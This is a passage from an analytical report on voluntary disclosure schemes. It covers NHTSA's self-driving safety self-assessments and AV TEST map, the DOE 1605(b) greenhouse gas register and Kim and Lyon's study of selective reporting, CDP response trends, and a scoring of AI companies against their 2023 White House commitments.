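Some companies have published more than the scheme requests, but outside it. Waymo has a web page comparing the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers, which is close to what IIHS wanted. In August 2026 Zoox published the framework for its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox explains how its engineers identify hazards, test for failures and decide whether a software update is safe to release. The article adds that developers largely judge for themselves when their cars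 are ready, because no federal performance standards exist.

A company with an old voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) may still be disclosing safety information in other ways. Waymo's most informative safety material is now its crash data, so judging the company only by the age of its VSSA would make it seem less open than before. Apple, Ford and GM have ended the projects listed on the index, but their entries could be mistaken for continuing disclosure.

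### The safety board's two recommendations

The strongest pressure to change the scheme came from the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash. Heavy Duty Trucking reported the board's findings that Uber's managers could check recordings of their test drivers but rarely did so, and that the company had worsened the problem by removing the second person from each car. The board also criticised NHTSA for putting advances in the technology ahead of public safety, according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

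In December 2019 the board recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from any company that tests, or intends to test, a developmental ADS on public roads (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate those reports and determine whether each company's plans include adequate safeguards, such as monitoring test drivers' attentiveness (H-19-48).

Compulsory reporting and evaluation belong together. Compulsory reporting alone would have raised coverage, but Uber could have satisfied the requirement with a general description of its driver training. An evaluator would have had to ask how often managers checked the recordings.

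NHTSA (2020) declined both requests in March 2020. It wrote that ADS developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective, and that the voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was greater understanding and consensus.

This is a reasonable objection to scoring reports against a technical standard. It is weaker against H-19-47, because NHTSA could require companies to publish reports without grading them. It is also weaker against the part of H-19-48 that concerns test drivers, because an official does not need an agreed measure of how well the software drives to check whether a company supervises its employees.

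In 2018 the Trump administration also argued that it had no legal power to make companies release such information, according to Laing. NHTSA did not rely on that argument in its 2020 letter.

When NHTSA sought to renew the scheme in 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, supported continuing it but wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient", and repeated both recommendations. NHTSA replied, much as it had to IIHS, that the renewal concerned the 2017 guidance, under which the reports were voluntary, and that it was not revising that guidance. It said it would continue to discuss the recommendations with the board. It also said, as it had in 2020, that research into objective ways of evaluating ADS safety was continuing.

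In June 2026 NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open. Its list also included H-20-10, a 2020 recommendation on what the agency should consider about school buses when it examines companies' self-assessments. However, NHTSA has never set up a process for examining these assessments.

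## The AV TEST map of self-driving vehicle trials

The AV TEST map, NHTSA's second voluntary scheme for self-driving vehicles, goes out of date differently from the VSSA. A safety report dated 2018 remains an accurate record of what its author said that year. Readers of a live map assume that each marker describes the present, so the map becomes wrong if a company ends a trial and leaves its marker in place. Keeping the map accurate takes work for as long as it exists, including when a project closes and its staff have moved on.

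AV TEST stands for Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing. NHTSA announced the scheme in June 2020 and put the map online that September.

### What participants could enter

NHTSA designed the form and left most other decisions to the participants. In 2023 it asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for the scheme, and the *Supporting Statement* for that request lists what a company could enter. For each trial, a company could give the dates, the number of vehicles, how often they ran, and the streets or areas they used. It could also add photographs, describe its technology in general terms, explain how it trained its safety drivers (the people who sit in a test vehicle ready to take over), and link to its VSSA. States and local authorities supplied much less, mainly short descriptions of their laws, guidelines and emergency training, with links.

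Companies could choose which items to submit, as Fortuna (2020) reported at the launch, and NHTSA did not recommend how often to update them. Joseph Kolly, the agency's chief safety scientist, told the trade publication WardsAuto that participants selected, validated and updated the data themselves. By 2023 NHTSA was reviewing submissions for obvious errors before publishing them. But it had first-hand information on only a few trials, mostly from companies that had applied for exemptions from vehicle standards, so it had little to check the rest against.

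The public website showed trials as red dots on a map of the United States, with separate tabs for states and companies, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). Clicking on a dot brought up whatever the company had chosen to enter. At launch the map showed 73 test programmes, of which 34 used shuttles, 24 used cars, seven used delivery robots and one used heavy trucks. Shuttles were probably the most common because three of the nine founding companies (Beep, Local Motors and Navya) built or ran them, so the mix reflected which companies had signed up as well as what was on the roads.

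The map did not list crashes. WardsAuto pointed out that it also omitted Uber's test programme in Tempe, but Uber had ended that programme in 2018 after the fatal crash there, so a map of current trials had no reason to include it. The lack of crash data matters more, because NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Elaine L. Chao Announces Launch of AV TEST* described the tool as covering vehicles' "on-road testing and safety performance". The items in the 2023 filing include neither crashes nor distance driven, both of which are needed to judge safety performance.

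### Membership from 2020 to 2023

| Date | Companies | State and local governments | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| September 2020 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| January 2021 | 26 | 23 | 52 |
| Mid-2023 | 31 | 24 | 55 |
| NHTSA's original estimate of the maximum | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The nine founding companies were Beep, Cruise, Fiat Chrysler, Local Motors, Navya, Nuro, Toyota, Uber and Waymo. The first eight states included California, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. In January 2021 NHTSA turned the pilot into a full programme open to everyone involved in testing, and its *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative* put membership at 52 "companies, governments, and associations". VentureBeat's *U.S. NHTSA opens AV TEST autonomous vehicle tracking program to all stakeholders* (2021) reported 26 companies and 23 governments, so the other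 three members were presumably associations.

Some of this growth came from the Self-Driving Coalition, an industry group, which said that all its members would take part, including the truck developers Embark, Kodiak and TuSimple. Participation then held roughly steady, with 52 participants in January 2021 and 55 in mid-2023, but stayed far below the 100 that NHTSA had first said might join.

Governments accounted for most of the shortfall. By 2023 the scheme had 31 of the 40 companies that NHTSA had thought possible, but only 24 of the 60 states and local authorities. Paperwork was probably not the main obstacle, since NHTSA expected it to take a state or city about ten hours a year. The agency said that some states had other priorities, or limited resources or interest. When it renewed the scheme, it cut its estimate of the maximum number of participants from 100 to 75, entirely by lowering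 the number of governments.

Some companies may also have left between 2021 and 2023, when membership rose by a net five. Uber sold its self-driving business and Local Motors closed during that time, so NHTSA probably recruited more than five new companies. The filing gives totals but no names, so it doesn't show how many of the 26 were still members.

At about the same time, FreightWaves' trade press article *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory* reported 19 states and 38 "nonstate participants", or 57 in all, against 55 in the filing. The two counts nearly agree if FreightWaves counted cities and other local bodies as non-state. NHTSA's 24 authorities would then be 19 states and five local bodies, leaving 33 other nonstate participants, two more than NHTSA's 31 companies. Associations or a slightly different date could account for those two. This is a reconstruction, since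 neither source explains its categories, but on any reading the total was between 55 and 57.

### The developers that stayed out

VentureBeat reported that Pony.ai, Baidu, Tesla, Amazon, Postmates and "Motion" (probably Motional) had declined to provide data by January 2021. Amazon had bought the robotaxi developer Zoox in 2020. VentureBeat did not give their reasons. Tesla's absence is the least surprising, because the company classed its system as driver assistance and could argue that it had no automated driving trials to enter. Some of the others may have joined later.

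Their absence meant that a resident who saw no dot for a town on the map could not tell whether nobody was testing there or whether the company testing there had not signed up.

Coverage was therefore partial, though any percentage is rough. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, cited reports that at least 80 companies were testing, which would put coverage at no more than about a third in January 2021. The program had 31 members in 2023, about half the number of companies (59) that NHTSA later counted as possible VSSA publishers. This is weak evidence that coverage improved, because the two company totals come from different sources and the industry was losing companies.

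Joe Moye, chief executive of Beep, told Smart Cities Dive that companies had two reasons to take part, which were to spread information about their work more widely and to keep track of what others were doing across the country. The second reason also suggests why a company might stay out, since its routes and vehicle count are useful to rivals, who could read the map without contributing to it.

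### How entries go stale

In its June 2023 notice renewing the scheme, NHTSA wrote that the data "may become stale" because an operator could enter a trial and "never update NHTSA when the operation is completed". Participants could change a trial's status on the website from active to inactive or completed, and could archive old information so that it no longer appeared, but they didn't have to do either.

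Companies gain publicity by adding a trial to the map, but reporting that one has ended brings no benefit and may draw attention to a retreat. Stumpf (2020), in *NHTSA's New Tool to Track Self-Driving Vehicle Testing on Public Roads*, warned at the launch that the map might show ten vehicles in a neighbourhood where there were really 20, or only three, if the company had not updated its entry. The map could therefore understate or overstate testing, but ended trials that stay listed push it towards overstatement.

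Trials that have ended but remain on the map can quickly inflate its count. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70 trials are running at any time and that half end each year and are replaced. If operators forget to close the entries for one in five of the trials that end, the map gains seven outdated entries a year. After three years it shows 91 trials, 21 of which have ended. Testing appears to have grown by 30%, although the amount of testing has not changed.

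The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to review the map periodically and to contact selected companies to confirm that their entries were still accurate. NHTSA agreed that accuracy was important. It said it already contacted participants about trials that had not been updated for a long time, and removed participants from the website when it learned that they had stopped testing.

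These measures probably worked best for companies that had failed, since a bankruptcy makes the news. They were less suited to a healthy company that had quietly ended one of its trials, because NHTSA would have to rely on that company to answer its enquiry. The agency did not say how many entries it had found out of date, how long it waited before asking, or how many companies replied. Its account shows that some entries needed following up, but not what share of the map was wrong at any time.

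The map's current coverage is unknown. Because there was no recommended interval for updates, no entry was officially overdue. NHTSA could have shown the date when the company last confirmed each entry, and hidden entries that had gone unconfirmed for, say, six months. A trial would then have disappeared from the map if its company forgot to confirm it. The UN Global Compact's rule for late reports works on the same principle.

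The map's categories were also becoming outdated. Companies had begun to move from trials to regular commercial service, but in 2023 the map had no category for full deployment, although a company could mark a trial as carrying the public. A company that moved from testing to service thus had less reason to keep its entries up to date, even if it was running more vehicles than before. The Alliance suggested showing trials and commercial service in different colours or patterns. NHTSA accepted that the scheme needed to evolve, but wanted more information on the need before it committed resources.

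### What the map cost

NHTSA estimated that a company would spend about 48 hours a year on its entries, or four hours a month, at a labour cost of about $2,900. A company with many trials might need 70 hours, and one with few trials might need 20. The estimate is a planning average that drew on the experience of a sample of participants, and it does not show that companies updated their entries every month.

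The agency's own costs were much higher.

| NHTSA's annual spending on AV TEST | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maintaining and running the application | $400,000 |
| Servers and infrastructure | $50,000 |
| Security monitoring | $25,000 |
| Staff (the equivalent of 1.5 full-time employees) | $175,500 |
| Total | $650,500 |

That comes to almost $12,000 for each of the 55 participants, about four times what NHTSA expected a company to spend. The VSSA costs the agency almost nothing because companies host their own reports. Nearly three-quarters of the AV TEST budget went to technology, and staff time had to cover coordination and account management as well as any follow-up on old entries.

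A sponsor that hosts a live record takes on most of the expense, so the scheme depends on the sponsor's budget and priorities as much as on companies' willingness to take part. The AV TEST map would disappear if NHTSA stopped paying for it, whereas VSSA reports would stay on companies' websites even if NHTSA lost interest in the scheme.

### The truckers' request for mandatory data

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents independent truck drivers, challenged the voluntary design most directly. In its comments on the 2023 renewal, it supported the aims of AV TEST but argued that voluntary reporting had not produced the safety data regulators needed. It wanted NHTSA to require manufacturers to supply data so that consumers, the industry and regulators could learn how reliable the technology was.

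NHTSA refused. It said that AV TEST was meant to give the public a central database of "high-level information", so making reporting mandatory or collecting information to evaluate safety was outside the project's scope. A spokesman for the association told FreightWaves that this was "a bit confusing" because NHTSA had the power to require safety data and had used it in 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes. FreightWaves added that the agency's June 2020 announcement had promised a platform for testing activities and "other safety-related information".

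The refusal is defensible on procedure, because NHTSA was renewing a voluntary collection and could hardly make it compulsory by answering a comment. It is less convincing on the merits, since NHTSA itself had set the scope it cited. Requiring every tester to list its trials and report when they ended would have dealt with gaps and stale entries without adding safety data. Requiring safety data would have raised harder questions about what to measure. NHTSA rejected both changes together, without discussing whether the simpler one might be worth making elsewhere.

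### After the approval expired

The budget office first approved AV TEST in October 2020 and extended its approval in 2023. ClassWeekly's *Automated Vehicle Transparency & Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) Initiative*, which lists the scheme's forms and approvals, gives the extension's expiry date as 30 June 2026 and includes no later request. There is no known notice of a renewal, replacement or closure, and it is unclear whether the map is still online.

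The approval seems more likely to have lapsed than to have been renewed. A renewal starts with a public notice and 60 days for comment. NHTSA published that notice in April 2023, and there is no sign of an equivalent in 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a long summary of its recent work on automated vehicles published a month after the approval expired, does not mention AV TEST. The report to Congress that NHTSA (2026) issued in March does not mention it either, although that report covers research and rulemaking, and the map is neither.

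NHTSA did ask in 2026 to renew its approval for mandatory crash reporting. It called the request a "reinstatement", the usual term for reviving an expired approval, so it could still renew AV TEST late. In January 2025 the agency had also proposed an obvious successor, AV STEP, a new voluntary programme for manufacturers, developers and fleet operators. It withdrew that proposal in 2026, citing the comments it had received and its progress on other initiatives.

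If the approval has lapsed, NHTSA could leave old entries online but could not ask companies to update them. All the entries would then become outdated, even if companies wanted to keep them current. The last published count of members dates from 2023, so it is also unknown whether any had begun to leave before any lapse.

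## What companies report when they choose the content

A company can stay in a scheme for years and file every report on time while practising selective disclosure, which means reporting favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones. Every sentence in such a report may be true, so an outsider can detect the omissions only by comparing the report with a separate record of what the company did. The self-driving schemes, including the AV TEST map with its optional fields, gave outsiders little to compare. Greenhouse gas reports are easier to check, at least in the American power industry, because electric utilities must tell regulators how much fuel they burn.

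### The 1605(b) register

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the US Department of Energy (DOE) to set up a voluntary register of action on greenhouse gases, usually called 1605(b) after the section that created it. Under the law, a company could use its record to "demonstrate achieved reductions of greenhouse gases", according to DOE's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). Congress thus wanted a list of achievements more than a count of emissions. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistical agency, collected the first reports in 1995. About 71% of the early reporters were electric utilities, and almost all of those belonged to Climate Challenge, according to *Testimony of Jay Hakes*.

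The rules let a company report emissions for the whole organisation or only for projects it selected, such as a more efficient boiler or a scheme to capture methane from a landfill. It could measure a cut against its actual emissions in any year from 1987 to 1990, or against an average of those years. It could instead use its own estimate of what it would have emitted without the project.

EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2004* (2006) gives results for the register's first eleven years of data. Direct cuts are those at sources that the reporting organisation owns or leases, measured in million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

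| Year of data | Organisations reporting | Organisations giving company-wide reports | Projects | Direct cuts from projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 108 | 40 | 634 | 63 |
| 1996 | 150 | 56 | 1,040 | 90 |
| 1998 | 207 | 76 | 1,549 | 148 |
| 2000 | 236 | 108 | 2,089 | 211 |
| 2002 | 234 | 119 | 2,055 | 265 |
| 2004 | 226 | 122 | 2,154 | 277 |

The number of reporting organisations more than doubled by 2000 and then levelled off. The EIA first counted 227 organisations for 2003 and 226 for 2004. It later added seven late filers to the 2003 count, bringing it to 234, so late filing accounts for nearly all of the apparent decline in 2004. Turnover was much greater than the changes in these totals. According to EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2009* (2011), 425 different organisations reported at least once between 1995 and 2006. Some of the departures were utilities that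 merged and then sent a single report.

The reports improved in one respect, as the share of organisations that reported company-wide rose from 37% to 54%. But companies came to rely almost entirely on their own estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Those estimates were the basis for 94% of direct project cuts in 1994 and 99.8% in 2004. Outsiders cannot check such estimates against records, as they could with a past year's emissions.

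### A true cut and a rising total

Suppose a utility has three coal plants, A, B and C, which together emitted 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990. It has since improved the boilers at plants A and B. Demand for electricity has grown, so it now runs plants B and C for longer. The figures are in million tonnes.

| Plant | 1990 | Now | Now, if it had not improved the boilers | Cut it reports |
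|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2, against 1990 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.3, against its estimate |
| C | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | None |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 0.5 |

The utility reports two projects and a cut of 500,000 tonnes. Both entries follow the rules, although plant B's emissions have risen by 10% and the company's by 7%. The cut is real in that the utility would have emitted 11.2 million tonnes without the new boilers. But someone who saw only the two projects would probably think the utility's emissions were falling.

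The result also depends heavily on the utility's estimate of what plant B would have emitted without the improvement, which nobody else can check. If that estimate had been 4.0 million tonnes, the utility would have reported a cut of 900,000 tonnes, even though its actual emissions would have been the same.

By 1999, 100 power companies had reported cuts from more than 450 projects, according to the environmental group NRDC, while the industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen by about 20% since 1990. That mismatch proves little by itself, because emissions might have risen even more without the projects, or companies outside the register might have caused the increase.

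### What Kim and Lyon found

In *Strategic environmental disclosure* (2011), Kim and Lyon separated participants from non-participants and compared the cuts that utilities reported to the register with their actual emissions. They calculated actual emissions from the detailed fuel records that utilities must file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an early version of the study, which covered eight years of reports.

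Participants as a group reported reductions even though their emissions rose, while non-participants' emissions fell. In the early version, actual emissions had increased in 323 of 550 reports, or 59%. The university's announcement describes this as about 60% of companies, but the figure counts reports, and one company could file several.

Lyon blamed the rules, saying that the problem was "not that companies are lying". Some of the increase occurred because participants tended to be large utilities with spare generating capacity and growing demand. Many of them would have burned more fuel whatever they did about efficiency. Non-participants were smaller and not growing as fast.

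Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity, or emissions relative to output. This result is more informative because growth in demand alone does not raise carbon intensity. Individual projects may have worked, but there is no sign that companies in the register lowered their carbon intensity faster than those outside it.

The evidence on why utilities took part is less settled. The published paper found that participants tended to face strong regulatory pressure, as Innes and Sam found for the 33/50 programme. It also found that pressure from environmental groups made a utility less likely to join, and suggested that these groups saw the register as greenwash, meaning publicity that makes a company look greener than it is. However, the 2007 announcement described participants as more likely to be in states where environmental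 groups had many members. The two accounts differ, so the influence of these groups is uncertain.

The unravelling argument, that readers take silence as bad news, holds only if readers notice when information is missing. The register's annual summaries added up all the reported cuts, which made it easy to overlook how many organisations had given no total.

Companies do not always leave out the bad news. Kim and Lyon, in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, consider companies that understate their environmental record as well as those that exaggerate it. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, studied American listed companies with poor environmental records and found support for an explanation based on financial materiality, or how much information matters to investors, rather than a simple rule of showing the good and hiding the bad. Researchers therefore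 need to test for selective disclosure, since an omission alone does not show that a company is hiding a poor record.

### When the register asked for totals

In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered improvements to the register. The administration also promised transferable credits to companies that could show real reductions, but in 2005 the department concluded that it had no power to award them, according to Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*. (CEI, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, is a free-market advocacy group.)

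The department's new rules, completed in 2007, shifted the emphasis from projects to whole organisations. A large emitter that wanted the government to register its cuts had to count all its emissions and calculate the cuts in a prescribed way. The EIA also began to rate the quality of each company's estimates. Companies could still report without registering, under looser requirements.

Only 30 organisations took part in the first round under the new rules, which opened in November 2009, compared with 226 for 2004. The direct emissions they reported equalled about 3% of the US total, whereas the company-wide reports for 2004 had covered about 13%.

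It is tempting to conclude that companies left because they could no longer choose their best projects. That may be part of the reason, but several other things had changed:

- The EIA accepted only starting inventories in that round, so no company could yet advertise a cut.
- The hope of credits had gone.
- The register had not collected reports for about three years, and companies had to use new software that the EIA admitted had "bugs and glitches".
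- A separate federal programme began in 2010 to require emissions reports from large sites, which made a voluntary report less distinctive.

The second round would have been a better test, because companies could have reported reductions under the new rules for the first time. EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Suspended* (2011) reports that the agency opened the round in April 2011 and suspended the whole programme a month later because of budget cuts. Companies could still send in data, but the agency would not review it. DOE (2025) proposed removing the register's reporting and certification requirements. The department also included the register in a plan to give many of its regulations expiry dates, but it withdrew the fast-track version of that rule in July 2026, according to Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

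Compulsory reporting appears to have had more effect on the same industry. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* examined power plants covered by the federal programme, which publishes the emissions of sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It estimated that these plants cut their emission rates by 7%, and that the effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies. The study differs from Kim and Lyon's in period and method, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a plant's published total is harder to present favourably than a list of projects.

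### CDP's numbers

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is the main counterexample to the idea that voluntary schemes lose members. Every year, the non-profit sends companies a questionnaire about climate change, water and forests on behalf of investors and large corporate customers. CDP (2021) reported that disclosures had grown by 35% in a year and by more than 141% since 2015.

| Year | Companies responding to CDP |
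|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 18,700 |
| 2023 | About 23,000 |
| 2024 | 22,777 |
| 2025 | More than 22,100 |
| 2026 | More than 22,000 (companies assessed) |

The recent figures show a plateau more than continued growth. BusinessGreen's *CDP secures environmental disclosures from a record 23,000 companies* gives the 2023 total, but BusinessGreen's *CDP* (2025) also describes the 22,777 companies of 2024 as a record. Both can be true only if the 2023 figure was rounded up, so the apparent dip in 2024 may not be real. The fall of about 3% in 2025, reported in ESG Today's *CDP Reports 70% Jump in Companies Awarded Top Sustainability Reporting Scores*, is more certain. The latest figure, from the Portuguese business magazine Executive Digest's *Jerónimo Martins é a única retalhista alimentar com nota máxima ambiental* (2026), counts companies that CDP assessed and may repeat the 2025 total.

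Most companies that receive a request do not answer. CDP (2022) reported that more than 29,500 companies had failed to respond, which implies a response rate of about 39% if all the companies that replied had been asked. In 2025, corporate customers asked about 45,000 suppliers to respond (CDP, 2026). Even if all 22,100 responses came from those suppliers, fewer than half of them answered.

Part of the growth also came from asking more companies. The number of large customers making requests through CDP rose from more than 200 in 2021 to more than 270 in 2025, and the number of investors rose from 590 to 640. The number of companies responding could therefore rise even if the companies asked were no more willing to answer than before.

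### Whether the answers improved

The quality of a company's disclosure depends at least on whether it answers all the relevant questions, whether its answers are comparable with other companies' answers, and whether they are accurate. CDP's published figures provide some evidence about completeness and comparability, but very little about accuracy.

Since 2024, CDP has offered small and medium-sized companies a shorter questionnaire. Almost 11,000 companies, about half of all that responded, used it in 2025, according to CDP's *From Preparation to Progress* (2026). The number of responding companies can therefore stay steady while more of them submit shorter reports. This need not mean that any company has reduced its disclosure, because a small company might otherwise have left much of the full questionnaire blank or not responded at all.

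CDP gave 346 companies an A for climate in 2023 and 751 in 2025, although the number of companies responding hardly changed. In 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026), 5% of the companies assessed received an A for climate and a quarter received a C or a D (CDP labels a D "disclosure").

These grades reflect more than data quality. CDP says that the A List recognises transparency, ambition and action, so a company can improve its grade by managing its emissions better as well as by reporting them better. The scoring also changed when CDP introduced the small-company questionnaire, which has its own scoring approach. Rising grades may reflect improvements in the companies themselves, better reports, experience with the questionnaire or changes in scoring.

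CDP has aligned its questions with IFRS S2, an international standard for climate reporting, which should make companies' answers easier to compare. But it now has two questionnaires, which makes comparison harder, and "responding to CDP" covers a wide range of effort. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?*, a study of large American companies in the S&P 500, distinguishes basic transparency from carbon management and from higher levels of action, such as having an outside body verify a company's total emissions. A simple count of responding companies does not show these differences.

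Accuracy is the hardest part to judge. Kim and Lyon could test the 1605(b) reports because utilities had to file fuel records elsewhere. Few CDP respondents have an equivalent public record of their worldwide emissions. The mandatory US reporting programme helps check emissions from large individual sites, but a company may own hundreds of smaller ones or operate mostly abroad. The number of companies reporting to CDP grew quickly up to 2023, and its top grades multiplied afterwards, but neither trend shows that companies' emissions figures became more accurate.

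### Why companies answer CDP

Both registers rely on voluntary reports, but they put companies in very different positions.

| | 1605(b) under its original rules | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the information | Anyone who consults the register | Investors and customers who request it |
| Who chooses the questions | Largely the company, by choosing projects and baselines | CDP |
| What happens if a company is silent | Nothing | CDP can name it as a non-responder |
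| What happens to a weak report | It joins the total | It gets a low grade |

A supplier that ignores CDP may disappoint a customer it depends on, whereas a utility that ignored the 1605(b) register gave up a chance to publicise its work. In 2021 the customers making requests included Airbus, Nike and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's. In the costly disclosure model, the request raises the value of being seen to report, and the annual cycle stops a company from relying on an old document. Naming non-responders makes silence easier to interpret, because outsiders know that the company received the questions.

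Grades also limit selective disclosure, but do not prevent it. If a company reports three successful projects but leaves out its total emissions, a scorer can note the omission. In the 1605(b) register, the same report would have added three projects to the national total. A scorer cannot as easily catch an answer that is complete but wrong.

CDP's recent totals reflect all these features, so they do not show which matters most. Pressure from customers is probably important, given how many small companies respond, but no comparison group received the same questionnaire without a customer's request. The sponsor is also changing. CDP (2026) announced in June that it would split into a charitable foundation and a commercial company backed by the investment firm Permira. A commercial sponsor has a strong interest in keeping its respondents, which could lead it to make reporting easier or ask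 less of them.

### Growth and legal duties

CDP's growth might reflect legal duties more than voluntary choice, because many governments now require some companies to report their emissions. CDP's *Keeping Pace* (2026) describes the 2025 disclosures as voluntary, but a company that has already collected its emissions data for a regulator can send the same data to CDP at little extra cost. CDP's alignment with IFRS S2 makes this easier.

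The timing suggests that existing legal duties were not the main cause of the growth in responses. Much of the growth came in 2021 and 2022, and in 2022 CDP still described compulsory rules in many major economies as up to three years away. Responses then levelled off as those rules drew nearer. But the expected rules may still have influenced companies, which could have responded early to practise for them.

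The type of company that responds is also hard to explain by law alone. CDP notes that environmental regulation tends to focus on larger businesses, yet about half of its respondents in 2025 used the small-company questionnaire. European rules can't explain everything either, since more than half of company disclosures come from Asia, according to Eco-Business' *CDP sees ‘greater than ever’ uptake of disclosures despite ESG backlash* (2025). The law may still reach these companies indirectly, because a large company that must report on its supply chain has a reason to ask its suppliers for data. A small supplier in Asia may be responding because of a rule that binds its customer in Europe.

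Legal duties probably help explain CDP's numbers, mostly by making data easier to supply and by giving customers a reason to ask for it. A better estimate of their effect would compare companies that came under a reporting duty with similar companies that did not, before and after the change. The United States may provide a test of what happens when a duty is removed. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end compulsory greenhouse gas reporting for 46 categories of emission source, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). If the duty ends and the affected companies keep answering CDP, their participation did not depend on the duty. But ending it would also remove one of the few public records researchers could use to check those answers.

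## What AI companies did after signing safety commitments

Kim and Lyon could check what utilities reported to the 1605(b) register because the utilities also had to file fuel records. AI companies file no comparable record of their safety work, so outsiders have to judge whether the companies kept their promises mostly from what the companies publish. Since 2023, AI companies have signed three prominent sets of voluntary commitments with governments: at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

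### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). All 16 made essentially the same eight promises:

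- to test models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, using both staff and outside experts
- to share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone who holds them run it
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarking them
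- to publish reports on each model's abilities, limits and risks
- to study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to apply AI to major problems such as cancer and climate change, and to support education about it

The promises had no deadline, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Only the promise on reports required them to publish anything, and the White House set up no way of monitoring the rest.

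The scope of the commitments changed between the first two signings. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read literally, the September text could apply to a fairly modest new model from a smaller developer, which the July text would not have covered.

### Scoring 16 companies on 30 questions

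Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company includes its AI systems in its existing "bug bounty" programme, which pays people who find security flaws.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team discussed the remaining scores until it reached agreement. They used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

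The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The table shows the results for each promise. The averages for the two groups are calculated from Wang and colleagues' published scores for each company.

| Promise | All 16 companies | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
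|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reports | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Major problems and education | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 69% | 45% |

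These figures measure public evidence, so a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose its work. Undisclosed work is quite likely for model weight security, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Companies have less reason for secrecy on the other promises. Those that offer rewards for reports of flaws normally want people to know about the rewards, yet half of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise.

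Some points were also easy to earn. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues generally gave them full credit for marking such content. That credit was worth four of the 30 points, which equaled Apple's total score. All 16 companies also received a point for belonging to an AI safety forum, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

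The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because the published score tables give Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the 11 companies that scored zero. Removing Palantir's three points lowers the average overall score from 53.3% to 52.7% for all companies and from 44.6% to 43.3% for the September group, so the mistake hardly affects the comparison between groups.

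### Did the later signatories do less?

The July group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. That resembles the gap between early and late joiners in Climate Challenge, but here the later group had only about two months less to act, and both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring date. Apple had only about five months, so its score is a poor guide to late joiners in general. Excluding the generous marks for AI-generated content would widen the gap slightly, from about 24 points to 28.

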